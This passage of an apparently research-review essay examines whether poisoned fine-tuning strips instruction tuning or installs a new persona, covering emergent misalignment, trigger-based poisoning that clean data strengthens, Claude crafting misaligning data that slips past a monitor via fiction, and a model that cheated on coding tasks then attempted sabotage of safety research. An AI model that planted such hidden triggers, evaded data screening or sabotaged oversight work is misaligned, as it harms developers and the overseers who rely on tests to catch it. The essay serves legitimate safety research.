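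The share of misaligned answers varies widely. It reached 40.7% in the Llama model trained on risky financial advice described earlier. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured 4.5% in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on bad medical advice. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were generally worse affected. Different questions, judges and scoring thresholds account for some of this variation, so a rate is hard to interpret without its control.

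In the same study, models learned their new task before they became misaligned. Stopping the training early avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance on the new task. Wan and colleagues had seen a similar delay with their "James Bond" poison, which made a model misjudge 21% of negative texts after two passes over the data and 93% after ten. These delays are consistent with the model slowly generalising from the bad examples, but also with it gradually losing its earlier tuning.

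### Was the tuning stripped away?

Zhang and colleagues make the case that fine-tuning on a narrow subject may overwrite some of what a model learned in safety training, so that its behaviour again resembles patterns from pre-training. An apparently new toxic persona might then be a return to the probabilities that the base model assigned to harmful words.

Wang and colleagues' experiments with a "helpful-only" GPT-4o are evidence against the idea that emergent misalignment is simply what remains without safety training. OpenAI had trained this version to answer every request, including harmful ones, and had left refusals out of its training data. If the idea were right, the model should have been broadly misaligned from the start. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, but only in a few areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. After training on wrong answers, it became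 broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as ordinary GPT-4o given the same training. Willingness to comply with harmful requests is therefore not enough to produce emergent misalignment, and the bad examples must add something.

The same comparison gave a different result under reinforcement learning. When the researchers rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. Safety training may therefore offer some protection in that setting. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own replies.

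The helpful-only models had still been through the rest of instruction tuning, so a better test would start from a base model, which has no instruction tuning to lose. Zhang and colleagues report that Betley's team also found signs of emergent misalignment in a pre-trained model. If that result holds, emergent misalignment doesn't require the loss of instruction tuning, although that loss might still contribute when a tuned model becomes misaligned.

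*Alignment Pretraining* also tested whether a better-behaved base model limits the damage. It took four models pre-trained with different text about AI and fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations. All four became misaligned on all three datasets, and their answers were comparably extreme, even where the model had been much better behaved beforehand. If the fine-tuning had pulled each model back to its base, some of the original differences should have returned. This isn't conclusive, since the four models' pre-training data presumably contained much the same material about human wrongdoing.

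Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models with 32 billion parameters on various narrow datasets. They then compared the misaligned models directly with their base by scoring answers for harmlessness, question by question. On 320 questions about harmful subjects, the scores of all seven fine-tuned models differed significantly from those of the base model. On 1,414 everyday questions, the scores of three of the five fine-tuned models did. A significant difference rules out a complete return to the base model's behaviour, but it is compatible with partial reversion, which would leave a model somewhere between its tuned version and its base.

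The scores were also weakly correlated, at about 0.3 on average, so questions that drew worse answers from the base model tended to draw worse answers from the misaligned models. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a possible sign of the base model's influence. But a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation, and some questions probably make harmful answers more likely from any model. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing whether models fine-tuned on *good* answers show the same correlation.

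Their experiment with answers from a chemistry forum fits the persona explanation least well. They trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted human answers to the same questions. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the upvoted ones caused some. In contrast, Wang and colleagues found that correct answers caused no misalignment, and Domingues and colleagues found almost no effect in their controls, which covered 12 of their 13 datasets.

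The source of the answers may explain part of this conflict. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on correct answers that it had written itself, so the training had little to change. Human forum answers differ much more from a tuned model's usual replies. In the replay experiments, replaying a model's own answers also preserved its behaviour much better than replaying good answers from other sources. Controls that use a model's own writing may therefore understate how much ordinary fine-tuning erodes a model's tuned behaviour.

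After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, 200 harmless examples were enough to remove its misalignment on Wang and colleagues' tests, even when the examples had nothing to do with alignment. This suggests that the assistant's normal behaviour was still available, but the evidence is inconclusive because nobody gave a base model the same 200 examples for comparison.

The models more likely learned to misbehave than returned to base-model behaviour, though losing some of their safety training probably contributed. None of the evidence suggests that they had stopped treating prompts as requests.

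### How complete is the new persona?

In some reasoning models, the change is visible in the written reasoning. Wang and colleagues read the reasoning that o3-mini produced before its answers. The original model's reasoning often included a statement that it was answering as ChatGPT. In versions rewarded for wrong answers, the reasoning sometimes included the name of another character instead, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy persona". The researchers also found internal signals that correspond to such characters.

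The change can carry over into long tasks. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans describes an Anthropic model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then attempted sabotage when researchers had it help with safety research in a real codebase. A model that can do this is treacherous, but it is still working as an assistant.

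Li and colleagues argue that talk of an evil persona is overstated. They took 822 prompts from real chatbot users and used the original tuned model's internal representation to measure how close each prompt was to the harmful fine-tuning data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to that data drew more harmful answers after the fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Before the fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero.

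Models that were only told to be evil had a higher average harm score, at 50 out of 100 compared with 28, but their scores had no consistent relationship with distance. Changing the format of the training examples while keeping the content, for example by turning medical advice into code that returned the same advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

These results are good evidence against a complete change of character, but they don't rule out a persona that appears mainly when a prompt resembles the fine-tuning data. They also give little support to reversion, since a general return to base-model behaviour should show up on all kinds of prompts. However, reversion can also be local, as training on Chinese text changed a model much more in Chinese than in English.

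### Replies that nobody counts

Like the crude-text experiment, most of these studies leave out incoherent replies, which may include the ones that look most like reversion. Domingues and colleagues counted only replies that scored above 50 out of 100 for coherence, and Wang and colleagues replaced incoherent replies with newly generated ones. The published rates therefore mostly describe replies in which the model was still acting as an assistant.

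Wang and colleagues chose versions of each model with less than 5% incoherent output, so incoherent replies can't have been very common in their reinforcement-learning results. They selected models this way because incoherence rose as training went on. It would be useful to know whether the later models' incoherent replies were mostly gibberish, which would mean the models were damaged, or mostly fluent continuations of the prompt, which would mean the models had partly reverted towards base-model behaviour as well as changing persona.

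Models trained on code pose a similar problem because they sometimes answer ordinary questions with code. Wang and colleagues don't count these answers as misaligned. The answers depart from assistant behaviour, but they may not be a return to base-model behaviour, because the models had just been trained to write code.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding many good examples often offsets a few bad ones. In Xing and colleagues' experiment, replacing a fifth of the low-quality posts with good ones prevented most of the harm. Replaying a model's own answers also protected it from narrow fine-tuning. However, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data has the opposite effect under some conditions.

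In the main experiment, a copy of the model Qwen3-8B that had been told to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, all requested by a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from the output of a copy of itself even when the output seems unrelated. When the researchers trained the original model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for users with other names or no name, without the German instruction, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

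The extra training wasn't the cause. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%. The effect also appeared with other kinds of data:

| Poisoned examples | Behaviour measured | Poison alone, with trigger (%) | Clean data added, with trigger (%) | Clean data added, no trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
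| Number lists | Answers in German | 0 | 72.0 | 0 |
| Obsolete bird names | Writes like someone from the 19th century | 8.1 | 71.9 | Low |
| Answers that game a test | Gives misaligned answers | 6.7 | 15.7 | 4.5 |
| Mislabelled images of digits | Misreads other digits | 9.8 | 60.5 | 0.3 or less |

The third row is the most relevant to safety. The poison alone had little effect compared with the untrained model, which gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. Mixing in clean answers made the model give misaligned answers noticeably more often when the prompt contained the instruction that had accompanied the poisoned examples. A similar instruction absent from training had a weaker effect, with 9.5% of answers misaligned, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model. Under an ordinary assistant prompt, the rate hardly changed. The total number of examples stayed the same, so the mixture contained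 less poison than the poison-only version, which did almost no harm.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so a learner can't tell which one goes with the unwanted behaviour. It tends to credit the task, which is the more prominent of the two. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, and this leaves the trigger as the better explanation. The share of the behaviour that appears when the trigger is present in an ordinary chat is

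L = 1 / [1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀)]

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly the learner resists changing its response to the task and to the trigger.

With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 1,500 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.44, and adding 100,000 raises it to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 0.03 however many there are. The number of poisoned examples still matters, since 100 poisoned examples with 100,000 clean ones give an L of only 0.06.

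The experiments broadly follow this pattern. Replacing the matching clean examples with general instruction data produced no German answers and almost no 19th-century ones, though it slightly increased misalignment in the third experiment. When the researchers removed the names from the number-list prompts, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. An exception was a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, which learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data.

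This helps reconcile the study with earlier evidence that clean data protects a model. Xing and colleagues' junk posts had no trigger, so good posts could only counteract them. When poison has a distinguishing feature, clean data can teach the model to confine the bad behaviour mostly to prompts with that feature or something like it. The model would then look healthy in ordinary tests. In some cases, clean data can also help the model learn behaviour it would otherwise have missed. Clarke and colleagues tested only small language models, almost always with LoRA, so it's uncertain how far the result extends to large models or to pre-training.

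In all of Clarke and colleagues' language experiments, the model became a different assistant and kept answering. But the same reasoning suggests how partial reversion could arise. If a developer trained a tuned model on a mixture of raw documents without the chat template and good conversations with it, the conversations might preserve the assistant's behaviour inside the template while teaching the model more clearly to continue text outside it. That would resemble the split in Morris's version of gpt-oss-20b, though his training included no conversations. Clarke and colleagues didn't test raw documents, so this remains a prediction.

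### Examples that look harmless

Developers also screen training data for harmful content. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this screening at Anthropic by asking Claude, the company's own model, to produce fine-tuning data that would misalign a small test model and still get past a monitor much like the ones Anthropic uses. Claude could practise against the monitor and, given enough attempts, succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

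The test deliberately favoured the attacker. A real attacker would rarely have unlimited practice against a company's own monitor, and Anthropic also uses other defences. The test still shows that a dataset can pass a screen and cause broad misalignment. Adding clean data might not prevent this, since Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that the outcome depends on how the clean examples differ from the harmful ones. A developer would learn more by training a model on the full mixture and testing it on prompts that resemble each source of data, including the fiction.

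Training on fiction also raises the earlier problem that replies can drift into a story and so look like text continuation. To tell whether the model has reverted to base-model behaviour or is still an assistant whose style has changed, researchers would have to check whether it tells stories only when the request calls for one or regardless of the request.

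## What weights and activations show about where instruction tuning sits

Most of the evidence so far comes from model outputs. But a reply that looks like text continuation could mean that the model has lost its instruction tuning or that the tuning is intact but inactive. Examining the model's weights and activations can help to distinguish these cases. It can also test the idea that instruction tuning is only a small change to the pre-trained model, which would make it easy for bad data to undo.

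Researchers call a version of this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, summarises it as the view that a model gets its knowledge from pre-training, while later stages mainly teach it a format and style for answering. "Thin" could mean that tuning needs little data, changes the weights only slightly, or affects only the last steps of processing. Tuning could be thin in one of these senses but not in the others.

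### How little it takes to make a base model answer

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), Hewitt, Liu and colleagues tried to make base models follow instructions using methods that seem unsuited to the purpose. They compared each resulting model with the same base model tuned on 1,030 requests paired with good answers. Another language model judged which response was better, with a correction for length. A model as good as the tuned one would win 50% of the time.

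| Change to the Llama-2-7B base model | Wins against the tuned model |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Training on poetry requests and poems | 23.7% |
| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% |
| Training on good answers without the requests | 43.3% |

The poetry model was trained only to write poems, but it wrote a recipe when asked for one. It wrote in the style of its training data mainly when a request resembled that data.

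The rules multiplied the base model's probability for each next token by a number from a small program. They gradually raised the probability of ending the text, penalised repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 tokens, such as "I" and "should", by fixed amounts. None of them specifies how an answer should relate to a request.

The base model could already match answers to requests, but it gave all such answers too little probability to produce them. Hewitt and colleagues checked how often a model gave a request's own answer a higher probability than an answer to some other request. The Llama base model did so 80.4% of the time and the tuned model 77.4%. A second base model, OLMo, gave similar results throughout, although its developers hadn't deliberately included instruction data in pre-training.

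If so little is enough to produce the behaviour, a similarly small change might remove it. Suppose that after a correct answer, a base model stops with probability 0.05 and writes another question with probability 0.95. Multiplying the odds of stopping by 100 raises the probability of stopping to 5 / (5 + 0.95), or 84%. Dividing the odds by 100 returns it to 5%. Training on long documents could reduce the odds of stopping in this way, because they contain few endings and train the model to continue.

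But malicious replies probably wouldn't have this effect, since even very narrow examples of answering taught the base model to answer in general. The assistants tested were also fairly weak. The comparison model was trained on only 1,030 examples, and the poetry model still lost to it about three times in four. A modern assistant might easily lose the basic habit of answering even if the rest of its training is much harder to remove.

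The ranking test could help distinguish reversion from damage. A model that had returned to its base should still match answers to requests about 80% of the time, whereas a badly damaged one should fall toward 50%.

### Tuning as a difference between weights

A tuned model and its base have the same architecture, so one can subtract the weights of one from the other. Jindal and colleagues call the result the instruction residual:

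residual = tuned weights − base weights

They trained the Llama 3 base model on a billion tokens of news and then added the residual to its weights. Adding the residual required no further training and raised the strict IFEval score from 9.8% to 37.5%. The original tuned model scored 35.3%, and training it directly on the news lowered its score to 22.6%. The model with the residual passed only about 12 more of the 541 prompts than the original tuned model, so that difference may be chance.

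The restored model did less well at mathematics. It solved 73.2% of the GSM8K problems under lenient scoring, close to the original 75.1%, but only 49.5% under strict scoring, compared with 75.0% originally, so it gave the right answer in the wrong format on nearly a quarter of the problems. The tuned model trained directly on the news did better under strict scoring, at 55.4%. The residual restored the ability to follow instructions and solve problems, but not the tendency to copy the answer format from the examples in the prompt.

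Still, the IFEval result shows that the news and the tuning can coexist in one set of weights, so a lack of room for new facts doesn't explain why the tuned model lost its instruction-following. A more likely reason is that tuning makes a model worse at predicting ordinary documents, as the perplexity measurements showed. Training on documents corrects this partly by undoing the tuning. A base model has no tuning to undo, so it can learn the news without this loss. This explanation doesn't require a special pull such as elasticity.

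The residual can also transfer between related models. Adding the Llama 3.1 residual to the Llama 3 base model gave a strict IFEval score of 37.5%, while the Llama 3 residual raised the Llama 3.1 base from 7.0% to 29.4%. The same procedure barely helped Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters. Jindal and colleagues point to the models' small size, but there was also little to transfer, since tuning had raised the Qwen 2 score only from 14.1% to 15.7%.

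Subtracting the residual from a tuned model gives back exactly its base model. Researchers could therefore measure how much of the weight change caused by poisoned data lies in the direction from the tuned model back to the base. Bach and colleagues made a similar comparison for the gradients of individual examples, but apparently nobody has done it for a model trained on a large amount of malicious text. Researchers would also need to test the model's behaviour, since different weights can produce the same output.

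### Small changes that keep the base model's structure

He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, looked for patterns in the difference. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as

W = U Σ Vᵀ

Each column of V is a direction in the matrix's input, the matching column of U is a direction in its output, and their singular value in Σ measures how strongly the matrix passes a signal from the first to the second.

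He and Cao mainly compared a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with its instruction-tuned version and a reasoning model trained from the same base. Tuning multiplied nearly all the main singular values by about the same factor and rotated the input and output directions almost identically. Two base models pre-trained on different data showed neither pattern. They report that both patterns also appear after reinforcement learning.

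The researchers tested the patterns by editing the tuned model. Replacing its singular values with suitably scaled values from its own base model barely changed its GSM8K score, from 85.1% to 85.6%. Using values from the other base model reduced the score to zero. Removing the rotation on only one side of the attention matrices (the weights that let the model combine information from different tokens) also reduced the score to zero, and the model produced nonsense. When the researchers replaced the missing rotation with one copied from the other side, the score rose to 84.5%.

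They conclude that tuning mostly reorients what pre-training built. That fits the thin-layer account, but the patterns may be less specific to tuning than they seem, because *any* small change to a matrix tends to have similar effects. It can't move a singular value by more than the size of the change, so it largely preserves their distribution. For a small change E, measured along the matrix's own singular directions, standard approximations give

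average rotation between directions i and j ≈ (Eᵢⱼ + Eⱼᵢ) / [2(σⱼ − σᵢ)]

difference between the two sides' rotations ≈ (Eᵢⱼ − Eⱼᵢ) / (σᵢ + σⱼ)

where σᵢ and σⱼ are the singular values. If these are 10 and 10.01, and the two entries of E are 0.002 and 0.001, then the average rotation is 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees, while the two sides differ by only 0.00005 radians. Large matrices have many singular values this close together, so a tiny change can cause large, nearly matching rotations.

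The results are therefore good evidence that tuning changes the weights only slightly compared with their size, but they don't show that the change is easy to reverse. A small amount of poisoned training would probably produce the same patterns whether it moved the model toward the base model or in some other direction.

If instruction tuning were literally a thin layer, an obvious place to look for it would be the output layer, which turns the model's last internal signal into a score for every token. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) applied the same decomposition to this layer. In Gemma-2-2B, tuning left the layer virtually unchanged, so the tuning must lie elsewhere in the network. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, tuning changed it substantially, and some directions that had favoured brackets and punctuation in the base model favoured words from several languages in the tuned one.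 A repair or reversal method that changes only the output layer would therefore miss the tuning in at least some models.

### Losing the tuning without any new text

Instruction-following can also deteriorate when nobody trains the model on anything. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, studied pruning, which makes a model smaller by removing parts of it. They removed whole attention heads and other units, choosing the ones that seemed to matter least. To estimate a weight's importance, they used

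importance ≈ |gradient of the loss × weight|

which approximates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. They calculated this on just 32 examples, without updating the model.

At 30% pruning, the IFEval score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had fallen from 0.74 to 0.41, and its ability to produce correctly structured data had largely collapsed. Knowledge and reasoning declined more gradually, and the prediction of ordinary text held up longest. Pruning involved no new text that could pull the model toward pre-training, so the result supports general fragility as an explanation for a falling IFEval score. Someone who saw the same scores after poisoning might well mistake them for reversion, because the model had lost much of its instruction-following but still predicted text fairly well.

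Instruction-following didn't always fail first, though. The study's larger set of runs compared different sets of examples for choosing what to prune. When the examples came from books, 10% pruning cut the GSM8K score from 0.72 to 0.19, but IFEval fell only from 0.76 to 0.70. At 30% pruning, IFEval was at about 70% of its original score, and the average on knowledge and science questions was at about 68%. What breaks first evidently depends on which parts are removed and how the loss is measured. IFEval may also be sensitive because one mistake in a long answer can break a constraint, whereas a multiple-choice answer stays correct as long as the right option still scores highest.

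The replies weren't much like a healthy base model's either. On GSM8K, the share that Salim and colleagues counted as degenerate, meaning extremely repetitive, rose from 0.3% in the original model to 27% at 50% pruning. In one example, the pruned model wrote a long string of "+ 3" while working out someone's age. A base model can also get stuck in loops, and the researchers didn't compare the pruned models with a base model or count replies that fluently continued the prompt, so some pruned models may have partly reverted as well as broken down.

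### Tuning begins in the early layers

If tuning affected only the last steps of processing, a hybrid with a base model's lower layers and its tuned version's upper layers should behave like the tuned model. Laubrock built such hybrids in November 2026, in a study of six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their tuned versions.

The main task was to judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI. The study scored the models with d′, a measure of how well a judge separates two groups. A d′ of 0 is chance, 1 means putting about 76% of pairs in the right order, and a negative value means putting most pairs in the wrong order. Tuning lowered d′ by 0.34 on average. The table shows the results for Apertus 1.5 8B, a 32-layer model, on textbook summaries. "Tuned" here means after supervised tuning.

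| First 8 layers | Other 24 layers | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 |
| Tuned | Tuned | −0.04 |
| Base | Tuned | 0.59 |
| Tuned | Base | −0.50 |

The first eight layers determined the outcome, even though three-quarters of each hybrid came from the other model. In OLMo 2 7B, the first six tuned layers alone reproduced the whole effect of tuning on this task. But both Apertus hybrids gave results outside the range of their source models' results, so mixing layers can itself affect the results.

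Tuning changed relatively little about how the models represented the texts themselves. Laubrock trained probes, simple classifiers that detect a property from a model's internal signals, on one version of a model and tested them on the other. This lowered the probes' d′, a measure of how well they tell categories apart, by no more than 0.15 on average at the positions of the text, but by 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper layers at the position where the answer forms. The models still held the information but used it differently when they answered.

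Negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were a partial exception. Probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly in all six base models, but when asked directly, the OLMo 2 base model had a d′ of only 0.80. Supervised tuning raised this to 3.36. Laubrock then copied the tuned model's layer-12 activations for the statement into the base model. This alone transferred 82% of the improvement, so tuning must have changed how OLMo 2 represented the statement as well as how it answered. In three other models, the same transfer recovered at most 19% to 45%.

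These findings support part of the thin-layer account, since much of what pre-training taught can still be read from the model. But they are also evidence that instruction tuning doesn't act only at the output. Poisoned data could disrupt an assistant by changing early layers that later ones depend on, without making the model use those layers as the base model did.

Another experiment shows that training can change a model's answers without moving it back toward base-model behaviour. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled news articles. With the labels, d′ on new articles rose from −0.30 to 4.28, but on short chat messages it fell from 0.04 to −0.58. The features that distinguish AI-written news apparently don't distinguish AI-written chats in the same way, so the model learned a rule that didn't carry over.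 A fall in a score after poisoning could have a similar cause.

The study also suggests a measure of reversion that doesn't depend on long replies. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Between the two prompts, an ideal judge would change the log-odds of its answer by ln 16, or 2.77 nats. The base models underreacted, with changes of 0.18 to 1.40 nats, while five of the six tuned models overreacted, with changes of 3.67 to 10.93. If a poisoned model went from overreacting to underreacting, short answers couldn't explain the change. But the size of the effect depended on the wording, so all the models would need the same prompt wording.

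### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an Anthropic post, proposes that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, one can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give the response it contains.

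This fits emergent misalignment, and it explains why researchers can prevent the effect by changing the request to ask explicitly for insecure code. The responses are much the same, but writing bad code on request no longer suggests bad character.

*The Assistant Axis* looked for such characters in the internal signals of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers chose 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. They wrote five prompts for each role and combined them with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies per role. They averaged the internal signals for replies in which the model had taken on the role, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages differed most.

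In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, the models' default assistant was 0.03 from one end, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearest end on the next nine directions. Pushing the internal signals away from the assistant made the models more likely to call themselves something else, and stronger pushes often made them sound mystical or theatrical. Conversations with distressed users could also move a model away from the assistant without changing its weights.

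The researchers repeated the analysis with Gemma's base model and found nearly identical main directions. This suggests that tuning uses distinctions the model had already learned. However, they gave the base model replies that the tuned model had written, so the result shows only that the base model distinguishes these characters when it reads them, not that it would produce them.

This axis also can't measure reversion by itself. Every role in the study was a character answering questions, so a model could move far from the assistant by answering as a pirate, without reverting to base-model behaviour such as continuing a news article. In ordinary chats, the directions that separate personas accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in the models' activations. To use the axis after poisoning, researchers would also need to place the base model on it and check whether the poisoned model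 had stopped answering questions.

### What each account predicts after poisoning

In both the thin-layer and persona accounts, most of an assistant's abilities come from pre-training, but the two accounts suggest different results from training the assistant on bad data.

| New training data | If tuning is a thin layer | If tuning selects a character |
|---|---|---|
| Raw documents without chat markers | Assistant behaviour fades and the base model shows through | The assistant changes little inside the template, unless the documents affect its character |
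| Malicious replies | The tuning fades and replies move toward the base model's | A worse character takes over, but still answers |
| Some good replies afterwards | Behaviour returns quickly | Behaviour returns quickly |

In the studies of emergent misalignment, malicious replies mostly produced the result in the last column. Both accounts predict quick recovery, so it doesn't distinguish them.

The evidence from raw documents is divided. The persona account fits gpt-oss-20b-base, which still acted as an assistant inside its original template. It fits less well with the experiments on short news passages, in which instruction-following declined even with the template, because news is little evidence that the Assistant has become worse at following instructions. Marks and colleagues could answer that training had damaged the model's ability to portray the Assistant, which is how they explain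 some strange mistakes by ordinary assistants. But if any damage can count as a poor portrayal, the persona account is hard to test with scores alone.

It does make a more specific prediction about raw text that describes an assistant. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model saw no examples of this, but it answered in German when told to act as Pangolin. A large collection of documents about a malicious assistant could therefore change an assistant's behaviour without removing its ability to answer. That would be a change of persona, even though the poison had the same raw format as pre-training text.

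Under both accounts, a tuned model can write like a base model in some contexts. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, it continued the request as part of a computer file.

However, some effects of tuning extend beyond the assistant's replies to the model's predictions of what a user will write. Marks and colleagues wrote an unfinished message in which a user promised to flip a coin to choose the assistant's task. Heads meant a probability problem, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message, it gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances, and the difference persisted across 50 versions of the test.

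Sonnet 4.5 also declined to continue a plain document that began as instructions for making anthrax. It always changed the subject, even though the document had no chat formatting to cue the assistant role, so at least some of its safety behaviour doesn't depend on the template. If a model retrained on raw text starts to continue such documents, as Morris's did, it may have lost part of its tuning rather than just left the assistant role. Confirming this would require testing the original model in the same format.

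These results make it unlikely that tuning changes only the style of replies, and heavier tuning may change even more. Marks and colleagues expect models to become less like their base models as developers do more post-training. They cite work in which small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire abilities that their base models lacked. If poisoned data removed such an ability, the model would be closer to its base in that respect, but a few good examples probably wouldn't restore the ability.
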